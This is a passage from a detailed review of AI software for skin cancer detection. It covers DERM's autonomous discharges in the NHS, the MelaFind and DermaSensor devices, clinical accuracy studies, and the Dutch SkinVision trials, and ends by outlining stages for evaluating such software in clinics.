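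| Autonomous decision | She stays on the urgent pathway; at a score of 0.01, she would get a discharge letter | Discharged patients have cancer no more often than under the existing service, and somebody has followed them up to check |

The most likely diagnosis here is an ordinary mole, but a biopsy is still sensible because a 12% risk of melanoma is too high to ignore. An accurate ranked list of diagnoses could therefore falsely reassure a doctor.

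A clinician who reads the output and then acts is responsible for the decision. NICE states that its guidance does not override "the individual responsibility of healthcare professionals". The manufacturer is responsible for whether the device performs as claimed. With an autonomous discharge, no clinician has judged the patient's case. If her mole turns out to be a melanoma, the error stems from earlier decisions by the company that set the threshold, the hospital that chose to act on benign results without a review, and the staff member who judged the mole suitable for the software. How a court would divide legal liability among them is a separate question.

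### What a single photograph leaves out

A single photograph cannot show that the woman's mole has grown, or how it feels. It also leaves out other things that a dermatologist who examines her can use:

- her history, such as an earlier melanoma or a parent who had one
- her other moles, because a mole that would look odd on most people may match dozens of others on her
- the search that found the lesion in the first place.

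A history of recent change does little to distinguish cancers from harmless lesions among people whose GP has already referred them urgently. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) tested DERM at a London hospital. Patients reported a recent change in 86% of the lesions, but only 8.5% were cancers.

Searching for lesions matters more than assessing them, because software cannot assess a lesion that is missing from its input. Patients do much of the searching themselves. *Clinical Perspective of 3D Total Body Photography* cites a survey in which patients found over half of the melanomas.

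Many melanomas also bypass the software after a doctor has become involved. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 25% of melanomas turn up in non-urgent referrals or follow-up appointments. About a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for DERM. If melanomas are as likely to be ineligible as other lesions, DERM on the urgent pathway would see only about 56% of the melanomas that doctors diagnose, and at 95% sensitivity it would flag 53%. The London trial is consistent with this, since DERM could not assess three of its 11 melanomas because one was on a scar, one was larger than the lens and one had no image. Such lesions go to a dermatologist, so they are not necessarily missed, but the 95% sensitivity figure does not cover them.

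### One trial, two tasks

*Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence* (Menzies, Sinz and colleagues, 2023) tested diagnosis and management separately at centres in Australia and Austria.

The diagnostic part of the study covered 172 pigmented lesions that specialists had already selected for biopsy or removal. Almost half (84) were malignant, according to OR Manager (2023). HealthDay's *AI accurate in diagnosing suspicious skin lesions* (2023) reports that the best-performing algorithm, which chose among seven diagnoses, came within 1.2 percentage points of the specialists' accuracy.

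The management part covered 5,696 pigmented lesions, only 18 of them malignant, on 66 high-risk patients. Specialists did better than the software at choosing whether to dismiss, monitor or biopsy each lesion. Harald Kittler, one of the researchers, explained in MedUni Vienna's *Skin cancer diagnoses using AI* that the software tended to recommend removing more benign lesions than experts would.

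A small loss of specificity matters much more in management because there are so many more harmless lesions. The second part had 5,678, so each percentage point lost would mean removing or monitoring about 57 more lesions, or nearly one per patient. The same loss in the first part would affect about one lesion in total. A specialist looking at the whole patient can also see that a slightly irregular mole resembles the patient's other moles and leave it alone.

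Two summaries of this trial reach opposite conclusions, but each is right about one of the trial's two tasks. MedUni Vienna's headline said AI diagnoses were as reliable as those of experts, while Marsden and colleagues cite the trial as finding the software significantly inferior to specialists.

Doctors' decisions can also differ from what their diagnoses suggest, often to the patient's benefit. In the London trial, the dermatologists reading the photographs mistook one of the eight eligible melanomas for a damaged growth of blood vessels, but they still sent all eight patients for a biopsy or to a skin cancer clinic. They also thought that eight of the 46 basal cell carcinomas were pre-cancerous or benign, and referred them anyway. A comparison that scored only their diagnoses would have counted these nine cases as errors.

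### MelaFind and DermaSensor

Regulators judge a device against its intended use, which states who may use it, on which patients and for what decision. A device can meet that standard and still help little with the decision.

MelaFind is the clearest example of this distinction. It shone visible and near-infrared light up to 2.5 mm into the skin and measured how disorganised a lesion's structure was. In November 2011, the FDA approved it to give dermatologists additional information when deciding whether to biopsy. The main study behind the approval enrolled nearly 1,400 patients with 1,831 lesions. MelaFind flagged 172 of 175 melanomas and other high-grade lesions, a sensitivity of 98.3%. Its specificity was 10.8%, compared with 5.6% for the dermatologists.

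MelaFind had nearly twice the dermatologists' specificity, but it still flagged 89.2% of harmless lesions, along with 98.3% of melanomas. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of melanoma by only 1.1 (98.3 ÷ 89.2), which would raise a dermatologist's estimate of a 10% risk to 11%. An all-clear was much more informative, since it would lower the same estimate to under 2%, but MelaFind rarely gave one. In a smaller study of 47 lesions, it recommended a biopsy for 44, and one of the three it cleared was malignant. The device left the market in 2017, partly because of its low specificity, the unnecessary biopsies that resulted and its narrow range of uses.

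DermaSensor, which the FDA cleared in January 2024, is a handheld device that also uses light but is intended to inform referrals, not biopsies. The doctor takes five recordings and an algorithm analyses them. The Hospitalist (2024) reports a study in which the device had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 32.5% for melanoma. Sixteen percent of the lesions it flagged were melanomas, and 98.5% of those it did not flag were not.

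By these figures, about 12% of the lesions in the study were melanomas. If the share were 3%, as in the American referrals described earlier, only about 4% of flagged lesions would be melanomas. The share that were skin cancers of any kind would be higher, because the device also checks for the more common skin cancers. Rebecca Hartman, who led the study with funding from the manufacturer, wondered whether the device might "bombard dermatologists" with referrals. That depends on what the doctors would have done without the device, as with the false alarms in PROVE-AI.

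### DERM after deployment: the company's figures

MelaFind and DermaSensor leave the decision to a doctor, whereas a benign result from DERM can be enough for a discharge. According to Stanciuc, 25 NHS trusts in England were using DERM by October 2026, and the South East rollout was beginning. Not all of these trusts let DERM discharge patients without review. Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* adds that the NHS retains oversight even when DERM is "autonomous". Staff check that the lesion is suitable, and discharged patients are advised to return if the lesion changes.

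Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for Skin Analytics, give the most detailed account of DERM in routine use, covering hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk from July 2021 to October 2022. The company replaced version A of the software with version B in April 2022. Version B kept all 248 confirmed cancers on the urgent pathway, labelling 246 as cancer and two as Bowen's disease. It cleared 73% of benign lesions in Birmingham and 70% in West Suffolk, up from 49% and 41% with version A.

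The 70% and 73% are specificities for lesions needing referral, which include pre-cancers and atypical moles, although NICE quotes them as specificity for cancer. Specificity for cancer itself was 61% to 65%. Version B improved on version A but labelled as benign 12% of the lesions that needed referral, about twice version A's share, though none of those 12% were confirmed cancers.

During this period, dermatologists working with the company checked every case that DERM had marked for discharge. They overturned 734 of version B's 1,783 discharges, and the hospitals found no cancer in those 734 cases. The hospitals had found 12 cancers among 583 overturned cases from version A. Thomas and colleagues concluded that hospitals could safely drop the second read.

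Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) disagreed in a commentary on the study. They pointed out that DERM had not assessed a quarter of the patients. They also noted that the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell from about 16% at both hospitals under version A to 8% in Birmingham and 10% in West Suffolk under version B. They suspected that many biopsy results were still missing, since cancer had presumably not become rarer.

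Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) explained in *Response* that most of the unassessed lesions fell outside DERM's intended use, for instance because they were too large for the lens or had an open wound. They accepted that results were still pending and that more missed cancers might emerge. The delay alone probably does not explain why no cancers were found among the 734 overturned cases. At version A's rate, those cases would have contained about 15 cancers, and even if half were still undiagnosed, finding none would be very unlikely. But overturned cases may have waited longer than others for a biopsy, and nobody biopsied the 1,049 patients whom the second readers discharged.

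DERM played no part in patients' care in the London trial, although the trial is sometimes described as real-world evidence. The company's researchers ran DERM on stored photographs and compared it with dermatologists who had reviewed the same lesions remotely. At the settings used in live services, which the researchers applied after the main analysis, DERM detected 63 of 67 cancers and the dermatologists detected 65. All four that DERM missed were basal cell carcinomas. The comparison may favour the dermatologists, because they had discharged 35 lesions that DERM labelled as cancer, and nobody followed those up. If three or more of them were cancers, DERM would have had the higher sensitivity.

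### Independent figures

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at the researchers' NHS trust in the Manchester area, from November 2024. None of the researchers lists an affiliation with the company that makes DERM.

A dermatologist remotely reviewed every patient whom DERM would have discharged. Excluding unusable images, there were 311 reviews, after which 231 patients were discharged and 80 were called in. Four of those called in had cancers that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. DERM labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis. Those patients saw a dermatologist anyway, but a hospital that gave actinic keratoses low priority might have kept them waiting.

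Four cancers among 311 is 1.3%, whereas the company's own monitoring implies that about 0.5% of cleared lesions are cancers. With so few cancers, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.4% to 3.3%, so the two results are compatible. The Manchester result shows that a second reader can find cancers the software has cleared, which did not happen with version B in Birmingham and West Suffolk.

The next table puts these results beside DERM-003, an earlier company trial that NICE describes.

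| | Company involved | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity for cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, version B | Yes | 99% | 61–65% |
| Marsden and colleagues, live settings | Yes | 94% | 73% |
| *Dermatologists reading photographs* | | 97% | 72% |
| DERM-003 | Yes | 96% | 45% |
| *Dermatologists in person* | | 94% | 77% |
| Earnshaw and colleagues, biopsied lesions only | No | 95% | 21% |
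| *Dermatologists in person, leading diagnosis* | | 89% | 61% |

DERM's sensitivity is fairly steady across studies, but its specificity varies, mainly because the studies included different lesions. Earnshaw's specificity of 21% is misleadingly low because every harmless lesion counted had worried a dermatologist enough to biopsy it. The dermatologists' 89% is misleading in DERM's favor, since they had chosen to biopsy all of the cancers, including those they thought were something else.

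DERM named the exact diagnosis for only 29% of the biopsied lesions, compared with 62% for the dermatologists, because it is designed to report the most serious possibility rather than the most likely one. Dermatologists who see "melanoma" on the screen may still read it as a diagnosis and defer to it. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign".

*Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), which the consultancy Edge Health wrote for NHS England, reports that DERM was right 99.8% of the time when it ruled out melanoma, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. Edge Health's analysis was independent, but it used lesions from DERM's own deployments and took the dermatologists' figure from published studies of other patients. Only 835 of the 33,693 lesions were melanomas, according to Skin Analytics'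 *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*, so ruling out melanoma in every lesion would have been right 97.5% of the time.

### The case on waiting times, and the objections

The argument for accepting some risk from DERM is that the current service also harms people by making them wait. In 2023/24, more than 650,000 people in England joined the urgent skin cancer pathway, and 120,000 of them waited more than 28 days to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Urgent referrals also delay care for people with painful conditions such as psoriasis. NICE cites a backlog of 441,000 dermatology referrals in July 2024.

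NHS England expects DERM to discharge about 30% of urgent cases. DERM's maker estimates from its modelling that this would save 13,500 consultant hours a year in the South East, or about 27,000 appointments.

Much of the saving depends on dropping the second read. While version B was in use in Birmingham and West Suffolk, DERM marked 29% of all referred patients for discharge, but only 17% were discharged after the second read. NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they run the service. Like NICE, it makes an exception for patients with black or brown skin. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for only 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types, of which one was a confirmed basal cell carcinoma and none were melanomas.

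NICE's committee first recommended more research, then settled on conditional use. It found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists, but noted that neither DERM-003 nor the London trial had tested whether the two were equivalent. Its other doubts were largely about the savings:

- A well-run teledermatology service also avoids many appointments, so the gain from adding DERM is uncertain. The company's own economic model assumes a specificity of 42%, well below the figures from Birmingham and West Suffolk.
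- Some patients may simply change queues. A dermatologist who rules out cancer can often diagnose and treat the rash or growth on the spot, whereas a patient whom DERM takes off the urgent pathway may have to join the non-urgent list.
- Lay members of the committee preferred an examination in person, and feared that people who did not trust an automated all-clear would go back to their GP.

Marsden and colleagues estimated from the London trial that DERM could save 259 specialist hours per 1,000 patients, but their estimate used a stricter setting than live services use. At that setting, DERM detected 61 of the 67 cancers, four fewer than the dermatologists.

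The number of missed cancers also grows with the number of discharges. If each of the 27,000 appointments saved in the South East was for a different patient, the company's figure of 0.5% would mean about 135 undetected cancers a year, and the Manchester figure of 1.3% about 350. Most would probably be basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. Dermatologists would have missed some cancers in the same patients too, so DERM adds to the total only if it misses more than they would have.

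NHS England has commissioned REAL-DERM, a study that will use the records of at least 200,000 adults to compare autonomous DERM, DERM with a remote review, teledermatology alone and direct referral to a specialist. NHS and university researchers will analyse the results independently of Skin Analytics. The study is still being set up, so the South East's hospitals are adopting DERM before the results are available.

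## What studies in real clinics have found

There is a good deal of evidence about the accuracy of DERM, and of skin cancer software in general, but very little about how such software affects patients. Most studies in clinics have tested whether software recognises cancers in patients a doctor is examining. A few have tested whether doctors change their minds when they see the software's answer. The largest comparisons of people with and without access to such software come from the Netherlands, where health insurers offered an app to their customers.

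### Accuracy in 11 prospective studies

In their March 2026 meta-analysis, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues included only prospective studies of dermoscopy with at least 20 melanomas confirmed by histopathology. They found 11 such studies, published between 2002 and 2024.

| | Software | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Range of sensitivity | 16.4–100% | 41.8–96.6% |
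| Average specificity | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Range of specificity | 37.4–98.3% | 29.3–97.0% |

The averages are almost identical, and Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues conclude that the software performs at the level of dermatologists. But the averages come largely from different patients. Nine of the studies contributed figures for dermatologists and five for software, and only three contributed both. If the software was tested on easier lesions, it could reach the same average while being worse at the task.

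The averages are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the software's sensitivity runs from 63.6% to 94.5%, so its true average could be well below or well above the dermatologists'. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide how large a difference would matter and collect enough data to rule out a difference of that size.

The software's average also depends heavily on one product. It combines ten results with equal weight, and four of them are for DERM (two versions at two hospitals), which misses very few melanomas. Without the DERM results, the software's average sensitivity would be about 69%. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (Diao, Zhu and Tang, 2026) pooled most of the same studies without DERM's results and found that the software was less sensitive than dermatologists. The lowest of the ten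 results, 16.4%, comes from the trial by Menzies and colleagues, where an algorithm had to rank melanoma first among seven diagnoses and did so for only 9 of 55 melanomas.

The three studies that tested both on the same patients allow a fairer comparison. Two of them tested two algorithms each.

| Study site | Melanomas | Sensitivity, software | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, software | Specificity, dermatologists |
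|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 59 | 88.1%, 83.1% | 96.6% | 78.8%, 75.3% | 29.3% |
| Australia and Austria | 55 | 50.9%, 16.4% | 61.8% | 94.0%, 98.3% | 85.5% |
| Germany | 38 | 81.6% | 84.2% | 88.9% | 72.1% |

In all three, the software raised fewer false alarms but recognised fewer melanomas. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues suggest that it could therefore reduce needless biopsies. The Canadian figures only weakly support this, because the researchers counted dermatologists as diagnosing melanoma whenever they advised removing a lesion, but counted the software as doing so only when its score reached 0.5. Dermatologists remove many lesions that they think are probably harmless, so they would have had a lower specificity than the software even if both had judged every lesion identically.

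Nine of the 11 studies included only lesions that were pigmented, looked like growths of pigment cells or had already raised a suspicion of melanoma. These studies left out most of the harmless lesions that clinicians see. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues expect that this raised the measured sensitivity and lowered the specificity.

### Suspected melanomas at German hospitals

The study with the most melanomas contributed only its dermatologists' results to the meta-analysis, because the researchers ran the software on the images afterwards. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) tested ADAE, the software used in PROVE-AI, on lesions that dermatologists at eight German university hospitals suspected were melanoma. They set the threshold using lesions from one hospital and tested the software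 on 1,571 lesions from the other seven. Doctors photographed each lesion six times from different angles, and the team averaged the software's six scores.

| | Melanomas flagged | Other lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| ADAE | 602 of 653 (92.2%) | 618 of 918 (67.3%) |
| Dermatologists' diagnosis | 479 of 653 (73.4%) | 760 of 918 (82.8%) |
| *Lesion flagged if either suspects melanoma* | 623 of 653 (95.4%) | 545 of 918 (59.4%) |

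(The 545 in the last row follows from the paper's other counts.)

Surgeons removed every lesion in the study, so the dermatologists' 174 errors on melanomas left no melanoma in place. A clinic would want to know whether it could safely remove fewer lesions. If the hospitals had removed only the lesions ADAE flagged, they would have spared 618 lesions that were not melanomas and missed 51 melanomas, or about 12 spared lesions for each missed melanoma. If one missed melanoma is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, that is worse than removing everything. Removing every lesion that either the dermatologist or ADAE flagged would have spared about 18 for each missed melanoma, which is about as good as removing everything. Some of the spared lesions would have been basal cell carcinomas, which also need treatment.

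In PROVE-AI, the same software, ADAE, spared 63 lesions for each melanoma it missed. The German researchers had aimed for a sensitivity of at least 85%, compared with 95% in PROVE-AI, and melanomas made up 42% of their lesions, compared with 16%. Both differences lower the German study's ratio. ADAE's specificity varied between hospitals, from 33% to 80%.

The results are more encouraging for lesions that the dermatologists found difficult. They rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and gave 147 lesions a 1 or a 2. Based on the published percentages, ADAE flagged 41 of the 47 melanomas among these lesions, compared with 24 for the dermatologists, with almost the same number of false alarms. When the dermatologists were most confident, their balanced accuracy was higher than ADAE's (90% against 82%). This fits Tschandl and colleagues' finding, from stored images, that software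 helped experts only when they were unsure.

ADAE also recognised 41 of 45 lentigo maligna melanomas, a slow-growing type that usually appears on sun-damaged skin, while the dermatologists recognised 27. But it flagged only 38% of melanomas without pigment, compared with 88% for the dermatologists, though there were few such melanomas.

### A Swedish app in primary care

General practitioners see earlier and less selected lesions than hospital dermatologists do. Papachristou, Söderholm and colleagues (2024) tested the Dermalyser app at 36 primary care centres in Sweden, on 253 lesions that doctors thought might be melanoma (*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based decision support*). Twenty-one were melanomas, 11 of them thin and invasive and 10 in situ. The app had an AUC of 0.960, and at its best threshold it detected 20 of the 21 melanomas and correctly classified 84.5% of the other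 lesions as not melanoma.

These figures are much better than the early prototype's, but the study included only 21 melanomas, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 76%. The researchers describe 95.2% and 84.5% as maximum values. If they chose the threshold after seeing the results, performance would probably be somewhat worse with a threshold fixed in advance.

The University of Gothenburg's *AI-based app can help physicians find skin melanoma* quotes the study's leader, Magnus Falk, saying the app "missed no melanoma". He was counting only the 11 invasive melanomas, and an app with a true sensitivity of 72% could also have found all 11. The university also reports that 99.5% of the app's all-clears were right, but calling all 253 lesions harmless would have been right 92% of the time. Panos Papachristou, the paper's lead author, co-founded the company that developed the app.

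The doctors used the app only after deciding what to do about the lesion and could not then change their decision, so the study measured the app's accuracy but not its effect on care. It also provides little evidence about lesions that do not worry a doctor. According to AJMC's *AI-based smartphone app proves reliable in diagnosis of melanoma*, the researchers warned that using the app on all of a patient's lesions could lead to "an unmanageable number of false-positive results". At 84.5% specificity, a patient with 40 harmless moles would get about six warnings.

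### Dermatologists who could change their plans

Only one study in the meta-analysis reported the sensitivity and specificity of dermatologists using software. Winkler, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network*, asked 22 dermatologists to examine 188 patients and give each suspicious lesion a probability of malignancy and a plan (no action, follow-up or removal). The dermatologists then saw a score from Moleanalyzer pro and could revise both.

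Of the 228 lesions, 38 were melanomas and 190 were moles. The dermatologists' sensitivity rose from 84.2% to 100%, their specificity rose from 72.1% to 83.7%, and the number of moles they planned to remove fell from 104 to 84. (Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues list the sensitivity with software as 91.9%. That is exactly the average of 100% and 83.7%, so they seem to have entered the balanced accuracy by mistake.)

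The rise in sensitivity amounts to six melanomas, and it may overstate the benefit to patients. A melanoma counted as missed if the dermatologist gave it a probability below 0.5, but dermatologists often remove such lesions. Their initial specificity implies that they scored about 53 of the 190 moles at 0.5 or higher, yet they planned to remove 104. They may well have planned to remove some of the six melanomas too.

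The fall in planned removals probably reflects a real change in care, because the clinics seem to have largely followed the revised plans. Pathologists examined 125 of the lesions. If these included all 38 melanomas, surgeons removed 87 moles, close to the 84 in the revised plans and well below the original 104. In PROVE-AI, by contrast, every biopsy went ahead regardless.

The 100% figure is also less certain because the plans were carried out. For the 103 lesions without a pathology report, the researchers relied on follow-up and expert consensus. If the dermatologist and the software both cleared a slow-growing melanoma, it could have been counted as a mole. The study also had no group of dermatologists who reconsidered their plans without seeing a score, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the software.

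### Trainees in Seoul

Two Korean studies did include such a comparison. In both, researchers tested versions of ModelDerm, which they had developed, on patients with a lesion that the patient or a doctor suspected was cancer.

Kim, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, divided 285 cases into two groups by whether the patient's identification number was odd or even. In one group, trainee doctors made a diagnosis, saw the software's three suggestions and a cancer score, and could then change their answer. In the other, they looked at the photographs again without the software. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 58.3% with the software and from 46.1% to 51.8% without it. A second look alone produced about half the gain seen with the software, and the difference in final accuracy between the groups could easily be due to chance.

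The trainees who saw the software's suggestions corrected 29 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 12 right ones. In their leading diagnosis, they recognised 18 of 23 cancers before seeing the suggestions and 17 afterwards. The software's leading diagnosis was a cancer for only 12 of the 23, although its separate cancer score put 22 at medium or high risk. Trainees who followed the list of diagnoses could therefore be falsely reassured about a lesion that the score marked as risky. The study included only one melanoma, which was in the group without software.

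*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (Han et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial with 576 cases at one hospital in Seoul. Ivanovic and colleagues count it as the only randomised trial of software that helps doctors diagnose skin tumours. Four trainees from outside dermatology and four dermatology residents diagnosed the patients, with the software's help randomly assigned for each patient. They named the right diagnosis in 53.9% of cases with the software and 43.8% without it.

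Nearly all of that gain came from the least experienced doctors. The residents' results come from Kim's doctoral thesis, *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis* (2022), which covers the same trial with slightly different figures. Healio's *Convolutional neural networks increase dermatologists' diagnostic accuracy of skin cancer* (2023) gives the accuracy of the German dermatologists with less than two years' experience, and the figures for the rest can be calculated from the totals.

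| Doctors | Accuracy without software | Accuracy with software |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees from outside dermatology, Seoul | 30.7% | 54.7% |
| Dermatology residents, Seoul | 56.6% | 51.7% |
| Dermatologists with under 2 years' experience, Germany | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| More experienced dermatologists, Germany | 76% | 86% |

The Korean and German percentages are not comparable, because the Korean doctors had to name the exact disease while the German doctors only had to separate melanomas from moles. The residents' lower accuracy with the software does not mean it harmed them. Those assigned to use it were right in 50.3% of cases before they saw its suggestions and improved slightly afterward, so the lower figure reflects harder cases or less luck.

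Kim also reports that the doctors gained nothing from the software in their first ten cases but up to 22 percentage points in later ones. They may have needed practice with it, in which case short studies would understate its value. But wrong suggestions misled doctors in the clinic, as they had misled readers of stored images. When none of the software's top three suggestions was right, the trainees' accuracy fell by 12.2%.

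The trial was too small to show whether the software helped the doctors recognise more cancers. With the software, their lists of possible diagnoses included a cancer for 84.2% of patients who had one, compared with 75.6% without it, but chance could explain the difference. Their answers also had little effect on treatment, because attending dermatologists examined the same patients and decided whom to biopsy. The trial shows that software can make an inexperienced doctor's diagnosis more accurate, but in most clinics the benefit to patients would depend on whether an experienced doctor was going to see them anyway.

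### General practitioners and their patients

*Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) is a small Dutch study of treatment decisions in general practice. The researchers recruited 50 patients who had contacted their GP about a suspicious lesion. The patients used the SkinVision app, which rates a lesion as high or low risk. The GPs made a diagnosis and a plan, then saw the app's rating.

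The GPs never changed their diagnosis, but they changed the plan for five of 45 patients:

- For two patients with actinic keratosis, the GP opted for a referral or considered a biopsy instead of freezing the growth.
- One patient whom the GP had thought low-risk went to a dermatologist, who found a precancerous lesion.
- One patient had a harmless seborrhoeic keratosis cut out.
- One patient with a harmless mole got a follow-up appointment with the GP instead of a referral.

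Four of the five changes led to more intervention and one led to less. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but dermatologists in surveys and reader studies also responded more readily to a warning than to reassurance.

The researchers also asked patients whether they would still have seen the GP. Of the 28 who had a harmless lesion and a low-risk rating, 15 said they would have cancelled the visit. It is uncertain whether they would have done so, and the researchers are running another study to find out. Only 22 of the 50 patients managed to use the app without help. SkinVision funded the study.

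### An app for 2.2 million insured adults

In 2019, a large Dutch health insurer offered the SkinVision app free to 2.2 million adults. About 1% of them used it successfully. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, compared a year of insurance claims from 18,960 users with those of 56,880 similar people who had not used the app.

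Among the users, 6.0% had a claim for a skin cancer or precancer, compared with 4.6% of the others. For moles and other harmless growths, the figures were 5.9% and 1.7%. For every 1,000 users, that is about 14 more people with a claim for a cancer or precancer and 42 more with a claim for a harmless growth. GPs also performed about twice as many biopsies and excisions on users. The estimated cost of each additional cancer or precancer was €2,567.

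The app may not have caused these differences, because people who download a skin cancer app are likely to be more worried about their skin than other people. The claims data support this explanation. Users whose lesions had all received low-risk ratings were no more likely than similar non-users to have a claim for cancer, but they were twice as likely to have one for a harmless growth, which false alarms from the app cannot explain. The data also did not include the type or stage of the cancers, so an early melanoma counted the same as a basal cell carcinoma.

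### The randomised trial

To remove the effect of who chooses to use an app, Marlies Wakkee of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and her colleagues ran a randomised trial, SPOT, with another Dutch insurer. They invited about 226,000 adults, and 19,009 agreed to take part. Three-fifths received free access to SkinVision for a year. The researchers told the others to see their GP if a lesion worried them. The table combines results from the preprint, *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, with melanoma figures from *AI Skin Cancer Apps*, MDedge's report on Wakkee's 2026 conference talk.

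| After 12 months | App | No app | Could chance easily explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with any skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% | Yes |
| Diagnosed with melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | Yes |
| Claimed for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% | No |
| Average cost of skin care | €63 | €47 | No |

The trial found no clear benefit in cancer detection but a definite increase in care for harmless lesions. For every 1,000 people given access to the app, about 13 more had a claim for a benign lesion. People with the app also had more operations. Wakkee said the team had expected more cancer diagnoses in the app group and was "a bit flabbergasted".

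A modest benefit is still possible. The confidence interval for all skin cancers runs from about 1 fewer diagnosis per 1,000 people to 8 or 9 more. For melanoma, the percentages correspond to roughly 30 cases with the app and 23 in the smaller group without it. A rough calculation suggests that the rate of melanoma diagnoses with the app could be anywhere from about half to nearly one and a half times the rate without it. Even a clear increase would not have proved a benefit, because some of the additional cancers might have been overdiagnosed.

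The people who joined the trial also differed greatly from those who did not. Over the year, 6.7% of participants had a diagnosis of skin cancer or precancer, compared with 2.4% of the more than 200,000 people who never responded to the invitation. The app does not explain this difference, because participants without it had nearly as many diagnoses as those with it. But a researcher who compared only the app group with the non-responders would have concluded that the app almost tripled detection.

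There are two likely explanations. People who already had a worrying lesion, or a history of skin cancer, may have been keener to join. In that case, the trial measured the app's effect on people at unusually high risk, and the results may not apply to everyone else. Alternatively, joining a study about skin cancer may have prompted people to have their skin checked, with or without the app. Wakkee suspects that this happened in the control group, which would have made the two groups more alike and hidden some of the app's effect. Claims from the year before the trial could help tell these explanations apart, because a difference between participants and non-responders that already existed then could not be due to the invitation.

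The trial also suggests that self-selection exaggerated the earlier results. Claims for benign lesions were about 3.5 times as common among app users as among non-users in the 2019 data, but only 1.5 times as common in the trial's app group. Part of that difference, however, arose because the earlier study counted only people who had used the app, while the trial counted everyone given access, including those who never opened it.

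SkinVision and the insurer funded the trial, but the researchers designed it. Its results apply to the app as it worked in 2021 and 2022, and a more accurate version might cause fewer needless visits. SkinVision's *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent* makes a similar point about an independent Belgian study, which used data from 2021 to 2023 and measured a sensitivity of 83%. Better accuracy would not prevent the extra visits by people the app had already reassured.

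Wakkee's team gave both groups free access to the app for a second year and will follow them for two more. The follow-up will show whether people keep using the app, but its long-term effect will be harder to measure because both groups now have access.

Evidence on the costs of other kinds of software is scarce. Ivanovic and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Lindsay and others of software-assisted whole-body photography for monitoring patients. Patients' results were no worse than with the alternative, but the researchers estimated a 0% probability that the photography was cost-effective for the government.

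### Outcomes that remain unmeasured

No study has measured whether people are less likely to die of melanoma if they or their doctors use this software. Such a study would have to be very large. The Dutch trial had about 53 melanomas among 19,000 people in a year, and if one in ten proved fatal, there would be only about five deaths across both groups.

Several outcomes would need fewer patients, but none of these studies has reported them either:

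- whether melanomas are thinner or at an earlier stage when doctors find them
- how much harm comes to patients whose cancer the software wrongly cleared
- how many of the additional cancers would never have caused illness
- whether patients wait less time for a diagnosis, or worry less.

In the most relevant trial under way, doctors can act on the results of Dermalyser, an app for detecting skin cancer. FindATrial's *AI decision support for detecting skin cancer in primary care* lists a target of 3,000 patients at about 30 Swedish primary care centres. The trial randomises centres rather than patients, and each centre works both with and without the app. According to Syfrah (2025), which reproduces the trial's registration, the trial began in November 2025 and should finish collecting data for its main result in May 2027.

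## What an evaluation in the clinic would need to establish

No single study could show that software is accurate in a clinic, that doctors use it well and that patients benefit. A trial large enough to compare patients' outcomes is slow and expensive, so it makes little sense to start one before knowing whether the software is accurate on the clinic's own photographs. Drug developers test in phases for the same reason. A similar sequence for skin cancer software would have four stages.

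| Stage | Question | Who acts on the output | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Is the software accurate on this clinic's patients? | Nobody | What clinicians decided without it |
| Small study of use | What do clinicians do with the output, and what goes wrong? | A few clinicians, with a safety net | The same clinic before the software arrived |
| Randomised comparison | Do patients fare better if their clinic has the software? | Clinicians at some clinics | Clinics that give usual care |
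| Monitoring after deployment | Does it still work after updates and with new patients? | All clinicians who have it | Earlier results, and clinics without it |

### Patients, comparator, version and threshold

At every stage, researchers should include every consecutive patient who comes with a lesion to check, in the setting where the software would be used. If doctors choose whom to enrol, they will tend to pick lesions that interest them or are easy to photograph. Researchers should keep lesions that the software cannot assess in the results as a separate group, and record what happened to them.

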